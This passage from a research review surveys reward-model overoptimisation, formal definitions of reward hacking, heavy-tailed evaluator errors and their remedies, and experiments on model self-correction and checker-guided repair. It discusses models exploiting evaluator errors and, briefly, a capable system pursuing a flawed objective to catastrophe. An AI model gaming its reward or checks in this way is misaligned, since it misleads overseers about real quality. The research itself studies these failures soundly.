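The formula gives 0.19 nats for 2 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, a model that always gives the same answer does not move at all, however many times the loop draws.

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

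best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it falls later. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. The whole gain is lost at 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The curve cannot be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

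The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 draws, then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws and found that the curve still fitted. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall was weaker. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a given number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

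Gao and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of the true score to two kinds of error. Near the start, answers resemble those the reward model learned from, so its errors are mostly noise and the true score rises more slowly than the measured one. Later, the answers are unlike anything in its training data, and patterns that held in that data no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment did not isolate the two causes. Its gold standard was also a model, so the experiment could not detect any gap between that model's scores and what people want.

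### What later work confirms and revises

The pattern has also appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in training against written rubrics.

The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified model where the true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

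√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing, because there is too little data to tell the better answers apart. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 therefore extends the useful distance by only 4.6 nats. Tests of this dependence on data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

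This law explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the proof, each answer's score is its expected true reward given the data, and choosing by such a score never lowers the true reward on average. The gain can fall only if the score overestimates the true reward of some answers, as it does for answer C.

### When a score is hackable

Some scores might be safe to optimise however hard a system tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They compare policies, meaning ways of behaving, by their average score and their average true reward. A score is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

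score(π) < score(π′) and true reward(π) > true reward(π′)

In other words, some change of behaviour raises the score and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the score is unhackable.

A score that leaves out part of the goal is not always hackable. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

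This safety disappears if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it can also clean the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time and do nothing otherwise. Switching from this policy to cleaning only the attic raises the score from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 1.8 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can follow any random policy, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward is the same for every policy. But if the system is limited to a finite set of policies that differ in what they do, less trivial unhackable scores always exist.

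Language models choose their words at random, so in practice nearly every score is hackable in this sense. But the definition requires only that a harmful change exists, not that optimisation would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It applies to a score that correlates with the true reward under the system's ordinary behaviour, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than it started. In the example with answers A, B and C, optimisation counts as reward hacking from 19 draws on, although quality starts to fall after four.

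### Rare but enormous errors

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the score so that the model stays close to where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

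Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/t². Then one answer in a million scores at least 1,000 points too high. If the model learns to give such answers once in 200 times, its average score rises by at least about 5 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.04 nats, less than for best-of-2, and the other 99.5% of its answers are unchanged in quality. With even rarer and larger errors, the same gain in score requires almost no divergence, so no penalty on KL divergence can rule it out. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing 1,000-point errors equally often would require a divergence of about 2,500 nats.

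Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Errors that average zero but depend on quality don't guarantee this. For example, if an evaluator is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones, extremely high scores will go almost entirely to middling answers that it happened to overrate.

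The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that scored high enough to justify the KL divergence they would add. They therefore suspect that the fall Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured came from errors that depend on quality, not from heavy tails. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible outputs, and reward signals from other sources, such as financial returns, may well be heavy-tailed.

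### What the remedies require

**Stopping early** works if someone knows roughly where the true reward peaks, which the score alone does not show. One way to estimate this is to check a sample of answers against the goal itself. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses such an audit set to decide when drawing more answers will do harm. Another way is to assume a limit on how much the score and the true reward can disagree, and to stop as soon as further optimisation might lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule of this kind in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

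The case for holding a system back is strongest where failure would be irreversible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed objective brings about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but finding that amount remains difficult in practice.

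**Staying near the starting model** works if the evaluator has no large errors close to the start. Answer C shows how this can fail, since the original model already gives it 2% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautious to be on each prompt by estimating how heavy-tailed its scores are. For loops that rewrite a prompt, Wahi warns that limiting the number of edits is no substitute for limiting KL divergence, because one added line can change behaviour a lot.

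**Combining evaluators** helps if they make different mistakes. Take the question with *p* = 0.01 and two checkers that each pass all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 17% to 80%. If both checkers pass the same wrong answers, the share stays at 17%.

Real evaluators are somewhere in between. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gave each answer the lowest score from several reward models, or reduced its score when the models disagreed. Either method prevented the fall under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, but that even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

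More votes can also reinforce a mistake that the judges share. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, and the extra calls did not help. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 answers to choose from, it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

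Updating the evaluator during training addresses the errors that appear far from the start. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into *k* stages, with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons at each stage, adds βd log k to the final gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Updating the evaluator does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, and each stage needs new judgements of the goal itself.

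## Experiments in which a model revises with no outside signal

The cheapest evaluator is the model that wrote the answer. It needs no tests, reviewers or second model, so a developer can add this kind of loop to almost any system with a couple of extra prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the best-known version from one model and three prompts:

1. The model receives the task with a few worked examples and writes an answer.
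2. It then receives the task and its own answer, with a request for feedback that names the faulty phrase or line and proposes a change.
3. It receives the task again, with all earlier answers and feedback, and writes an improved answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop has run four rounds. The last answer is the output.

In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to *n*. It then generated feedback that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and rewrote the code to use the formula.

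The gains varied greatly by task. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | One call | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Share of comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Share of comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Sentences that must include up to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
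| School mathematics | Share solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

For dialogue, GPT-4 judged the two versions head to head, so a 49-point difference there isn't equivalent to 49 points of accuracy. Revision still clearly helped less in mathematics, because the feedback rarely identified errors. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, it replied "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

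Good feedback mattered more than the chance to rewrite. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback was wrong about where the error was in 33% of them and included a bad fix in 61%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%.

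### The answer key in the loop

Other researchers soon reported that models could also correct their reasoning. Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues, whose GPT-4 counts Reitich reworked, reran some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review available.

On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one revision, and 178 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, perhaps because the wrong options sound plausible and a request to review the answer suggests that it is wrong. Llama 2's accuracy on mathematics fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two revisions. Rewording the review prompt did not improve accuracy for either of the two models tested this way.

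The earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as in the test where GPT-4 rose to 195. Under this rule, a model keeps its right answers and gets extra guesses at the others, so its score cannot fall. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% this way on the common-sense questions, which have five options each. Two random guesses among the untried options would correct half of the wrong answers and raise the score to 87.9%, so almost all of the reported gain could come from eliminating wrong options.

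Like an answer key, a unit test shows whether an answer is right, but a programmer can run the test on new work. Someone who already has the answer key doesn't need the model to find the answers.

Huang and colleagues found two more faults in the literature. One was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. When both methods used nine responses per question, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote over separate responses scored 88.2%. The other was using a weak first prompt. In Self-Refine's task of including given concepts in a sentence, revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang's group put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising that answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

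Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted the literature up to May 2024 by two flaws. They call an experiment unrealistic if its loop uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key. They call it unfair if the model could have given a better first answer using the information available to the loop. For example, a system that searches the web only while revising could have searched before answering.

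Two well-known methods relied on the answer key. RCI used it to decide when to stop revising, and Reflexion used it as feedback in one of its experiments. In Anthropic's early work on making models revise harmful answers, the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless answer. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts included examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts had proper instructions. This difference in prompts affects dialogue, the task with Self-Refine's largest gain, so some of that gain may come from the better prompt.

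After setting these experiments aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a prompted model improving its own answers on general tasks. They make an exception for answers with parts that are easy to check separately. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name. They also point out that the negative studies mostly used simple review prompts, so the results don't rule out success with better prompts.

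### Answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) followed up this exception in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, using five models and six benchmarks. The benchmark with the easiest answers to check was SAT, a logic problem that lists clauses such as "x1 is true or x3 is false". The model must give every variable a value so that all the clauses hold. Checking those values is mechanical, even though finding them can take a long search.

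The table gives accuracy in percent before and after one revision. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
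| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of SAT problems for any model, and in up to 13.3% of problems on the other benchmarks in the table. The three remaining benchmarks were word games, where most gains were small. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to a set of target words. Claude Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time and did worse after revising.

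Two judge models also rated how easy it is to check an answer in each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Revision lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which are hard to check. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles that the judges rated only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking, so ease of checking explains only part of the variation in gains.

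Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with resampling, but their SAT figures allow a rough estimate. If a fresh attempt succeeds as often as the first one did, two attempts with a perfect checker would solve at most 94% of the problems for Claude Haiku, 95% for DeepSeek, 85% for Flash Lite and 57% for Mistral. Revision solved 94%, 93%, 83% and 65%, respectively. Only Mistral clearly beat the estimate, but the other three roughly matched it, which is notable because they had no checking program. In practice, a developer would write one, since checking a SAT answer takes a few lines of code.

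The first prompt was only a request for values that satisfy every clause, while the revision prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one. Nobody has tested whether that instruction would have worked just as well in the first prompt.

Self-revision can also fail to help on tasks that are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran Self-Refine on newer models than the original four. One task was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and can check the result by simple arithmetic. On this task, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, and o3-mini's stayed at 86.7%. Averaged over five tasks, one round of Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score from 34% to 36% and lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by three to eight points.

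Wan and colleagues propose replacing the critique with a restatement of the task, in which the model lists the variables and constraints before answering again. This raised the average for all four models, from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The result is promising, but it is open to Kamoi and colleagues' objection about first prompts, since a model could also restate the task before its first answer.

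### One correction rate, two outcomes

Zhang ran the broadest test of unaided revision, with 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether given correlations support a causal claim.

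Two Llama models show how this can happen:

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, then wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, then right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong both times | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy | 17.4% → 43.0% | 89.3% → 88.2% |
| Correction rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Corruption rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |

Both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers, but one lost accuracy even though it broke right answers less than a third as often as the other. It had more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so by the accounting identity it needed to fix about 46% of its wrong answers to break even.

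The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ and five different instructions, ranging from strong advice to keep the answer to strong advice to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least.

Extra rounds of revision don't reliably improve accuracy. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models revise their answers up to five times. With free-form answers, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then often levelled off or fell, as the models began replacing right answers with wrong ones. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the models seldom changed their answers. Accuracy couldn't rise and then fall if the models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates, so at least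 one of those rates must have changed.

Llama 3.1 8B's starting score of 17.4% on school mathematics in the table looks oddly low, since the older and larger Llama 2 got 62% in Huang and colleagues' test. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic. More likely, many of its first answers were incomplete or in a form that the grading program could not read.

### Repaired answer formats

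Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, gets 20 wrong, and reaches its output limit on the other 20 before stating an answer. The grader marks the last 40 wrong. If the second pass finishes 15 of the incomplete solutions correctly and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, although the model has not corrected any mistakes in its reasoning.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

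total change = change in content + answers that became readable − answers that became unreadable

The last two terms count only right answers, and the change in content covers only problems where the model gave a readable answer both times. The main experiment used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. In the 12 combinations where many first answers were unreadable, changes in format generally outweighed changes in content.

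A readable second answer could still reflect a change of mind. To test this, the researchers kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to end it with an answer in the required format. In 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in content. Most of the apparent correction in these cases therefore came from fixing the format, though the two largest effects did not disappear completely.

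Format can also make revision look harmful. With prompts that encouraged long answers, the revised solutions often ran out of space and accuracy fell. With better prompts, most of the incomplete answers were first answers, so revision appeared to help the same models on the same tasks. Revision changed the content of the answers only slightly in both cases.

Users benefit when a second pass supplies an answer that the first response lacked. But a larger token limit or a fixed answer format would supply it without a second pass, and a developer who mistakes the repair for better reasoning will expect the gain to continue once the format is fixed. Some of the SAT results may also reflect more complete answers rather than better reasoning, because a list of values that omits one variable counts as wrong, and the revision prompt asked the model to check that none was missing.

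However, the readable answers may not be typical. Hard problems need more working, so their answers are more likely to exceed the limit, and the content measure may leave out problems where revision matters most.

### Stronger models

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* attributes the weak results of strong models to the depth of their errors. When asked once to check their wrong answers, the three models fixed 16.7% (DeepSeek), 26.8% (GPT-3.5) and 29.1% (Claude 3 Haiku). DeepSeek was by far the most accurate at the start, with only 30 errors. It fixed five of them, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%. The explanation also relies on the models' own sorting of their errors into mistakes of calculation, logic and setup. The models revised only wrong answers, so the experiment could not measure how many right answers each would have broken.

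Stav and colleagues' counts are separate, mixed evidence on whether stronger models make deeper errors. Gemini Pro was the strongest of their five models on every benchmark in the table. It had the lowest correction rate on BBEH's short answers, about 9%, against 14% to 24% for the others. But it fixed 25% of its errors on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, more than three of the other four models, and all of its errors on SAT. Deeper errors may explain some failures, but they are not a general feature of strong models.

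A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the errors to differ, is that the break-even condition gets stricter as accuracy rises. Reasoning models also work through and check a problem before they first answer, which may leave little for a separate revision to add.

None of these experiments included the best models of late 2026. Zhang tested no commercial frontier models, and Huang and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. The closest are Gemini 3 Pro, which Stav and colleagues used for SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and GPT-5.2, both about a year old. Chen and colleagues added two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. These showed no net change in content on any task, even where total accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points. But four of the five combinations had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' own standard for the main analysis.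 RefineBench, a benchmark that grades answers against checklists, also found little gain when strong models revised unaided. Training a model specifically to revise can change its two rates, so results from prompting alone don't establish what a trained model could do.

### Models compared with people

People often improve an answer by looking at it again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave paid non-experts and five language models the same tasks and the same chance to revise. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, revision raised people's average accuracy from 83.0% to 88.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9% to 81.5%, and DeepSeek-R1, the only model to gain, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. For four of the five models, repeated runs showed no detectable difference between revising an answer and answering again.

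The second task was to guess a film review's star rating. People reduced their average squared error from 2.43 to 2.00, while all five models' errors rose, by 5% to 29%. People had more room to improve, since their first guesses were worse than any model's, but the models had room to improve too. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted towards their default ratings. This would also explain why models often improved people's ratings, since those were further off.

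People changed their answers less often than models did, and more of their changes were improvements. The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in a further test.

Tao and colleagues go further and conclude that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer without outside information. This repeats the information objection, and the SAT results count against it. The objection is more plausible when a model predicts a film review's star rating, because the text does not determine how many stars the reviewer gave.

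### Deciding when to revise

If revision helps some answers and harms others, a system could try to revise only the answers likely to improve. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from the first answer alone, using features such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. These classifiers should be compared with both never revising and always revising.

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Classifier decides |
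|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The first row is the best case for selective revision, because the classifier kept many of the fixes and blocked most of the damage. In the second row, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder and the DeepSeek model, always revising was much better, and using the classifier lost some or all of the gain. In the last row, the classifier prevented a collapse but still did slightly worse than leaving every answer unchanged.

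A developer could instead choose one of the three policies for each model and task. In Zhang's data, the chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers in 10 of 82 settings. Zhang treats all the selection results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show in every case that training and scoring used different questions.

Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic about using a model's confidence to decide whether to change an answer. Their smallest models often changed their answers, but their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The larger models' confidence was more informative, but they rarely changed the content of an answer, so there was little to gain. Only one combination of model and task met the researchers' threshold for a useful gain, and it did so barely, with a negligible gain on held-out questions. They also tried an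 earlier method that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident. They did not reproduce its published gain with Qwen3.5 models on 400 mathematics problems, although an exact repeat is impossible because the original GPT-3.5 version is no longer available.

These findings may conflict less than they seem. Zhang's classifiers could detect whether the first answer was in a readable form, so some of their success may come from sending unreadable answers back for another try. A fixed rule could do that without a classifier or any estimate of confidence.

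## Experiments in which deterministic checks guide revision

When a revision fails, either the feedback was poor or the model made poor use of good feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, separated the two by making the feedback complete and correct. Models wrote texts to rules that a program can check. After each draft the program listed every rule the text still broke, and the same program decided when the model had succeeded. There were three kinds of task:

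- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words and include three to five given words or phrases. The feedback gives the number of words to add or delete and any missing phrases.
- Lexical: given words must appear, stand at given positions or end given sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a length range.

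Each of 19 models got 480 tasks of each of the three kinds, with up to eight revisions per task. Average success across the three kinds ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The table shows success rates, in percent, for six of the models on the first draft and after the last revision.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
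| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 → 70.1 | 44.8 → 54.8 | 77.1 → 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

Jiang and colleagues did not compare revision with resampling, but their exact-length results allow a rough comparison. If 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's fresh drafts succeed, nine fresh drafts would include a success on at most 38% of tasks, whereas the model reached 99.6% with one draft and eight revisions. The same limit is 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 79.4% with revision. For Qwen3 14B the limit is 19%, slightly above the 15.6% it reached with revision, so revising may have been no better than resampling. The feedback in this task is unusually helpful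 because "delete seven words" gives both the direction and the size of the change, information that a fresh draft doesn't use.

The gaps between models persist even when the models start from the same drafts. On 240 exact-length tasks that started from drafts written by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%. Model size does not explain the gaps, since Qwen3 32B succeeded on only 30.0% of exact-length tasks. When the researchers kept the texts fixed and varied only the requested change, each model made its own characteristic errors. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more.

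In most failed runs, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft. This happened in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of lexical ones and 90% of compositional ones. About half or more of the failures of each kind ended with the same text three times in a row. When the model repeated itself, the researchers tried clearing the conversation except for the task, the current draft and its feedback. On exact-length tasks, this made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM 49 points. Final success rose much less, by 11 points to 22% for Llama and by 5 points to 8% for GLM. Allowing more revisions did not help much either. Of 144 failed runs that the researchers continued up to a 32nd revision, 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama.

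### Repairing programs from test results

A failed unit test is harder to act on than a wrong word count, because it shows that the output is wrong but not why. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied a loop in which a model writes a program, a test suite runs it, a model explains the failure in words, and a model uses the explanation to rewrite the program. They compared all the programs the loop produced in total with the same number of programs written from scratch.

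The gains were small and depended on how the loop divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. On a set of competition and interview problems, GPT-4 did about 5% better than resampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it did 3% worse than resampling. Writing more initial programs helped more than repeating repairs, because a varied set is more likely to include a program that is nearly right. The quality of GPT-4's bug explanations also limited the gains. When human programmers explained the bugs instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

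Newer models use test results better, though the evidence that they beat resampling is thin. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems, and repair raised every model's score. For four models there was also a comparison with five fresh answers on 164 problems:

| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
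| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The lead for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems. Arimbur acknowledges that the two methods also used different sampling settings. Repair always took the model's most likely next token, while resampling drew tokens at random.

Arimbur reports that with Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and resampling used 231,000. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the count for resampling appears to include all five answers to every problem. Dividing by the number of attempts gives about 475 tokens per repair attempt and 280 per fresh answer. Repair attempts use more because their prompts also contain the failed program and the error. Resampling that stopped at the first success would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

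Models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. For the first two types, the error message often points to the line that needs changing.

In Verma's comparison of repair with blind retries, the small models gained nothing measurable from the content of the test output. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did exactly as well when it saw only a notice that its program was wrong instead of the real test results. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt did no detectable harm, so the harm in repair came from showing the model its own failed program, not from the longer prompt. Across six configurations from two model families, showing the failed program hurt more where first attempts were worse. This agrees with the anchoring explanation, since staying close to an earlier attempt does little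 harm if that attempt was nearly right.

### Detailed feedback or a plain verdict

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) varied how much feedback GPT-4 received from a perfect checker. In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. In Blocksworld, it plans moves for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with disguised names for the actions and objects. The model had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that the model solved.

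| Task | One answer | Pass or fail | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail in feedback makes very little difference and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Results on three of the tasks support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first faulty step raised success from 60% to 87%, well above the rate with 25 fresh plans. The benefit vanished in the disguised version of Blocksworld, which has the same structure and the same kind of error messages. Detailed feedback seems to help when the model is already competent enough in the domain to act on it.

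The checker's soundness mattered in every task. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected 113 of 118 valid ones, and the loop's success rate fell from 16% to 2%.

### Repairing proofs with Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a proof that passes really does establish the theorem as written. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple repair loop around it:

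1. A language model receives the theorem, together with notes on earlier attempts, and can search Lean's mathematical library or the web. It writes a complete proof, or one with placeholders for the parts it has not worked out.
2. Lean compiles the proof. If a step fails, the loop returns the error message. If there are placeholders, it returns what remains to be proved at each one.
3. If the proof compiles without placeholders or extra axioms, a second model checks that the first has not altered the theorem or used a trick.
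4. If the proof fails at any stage, the model updates its notes and tries again, up to 50 times.

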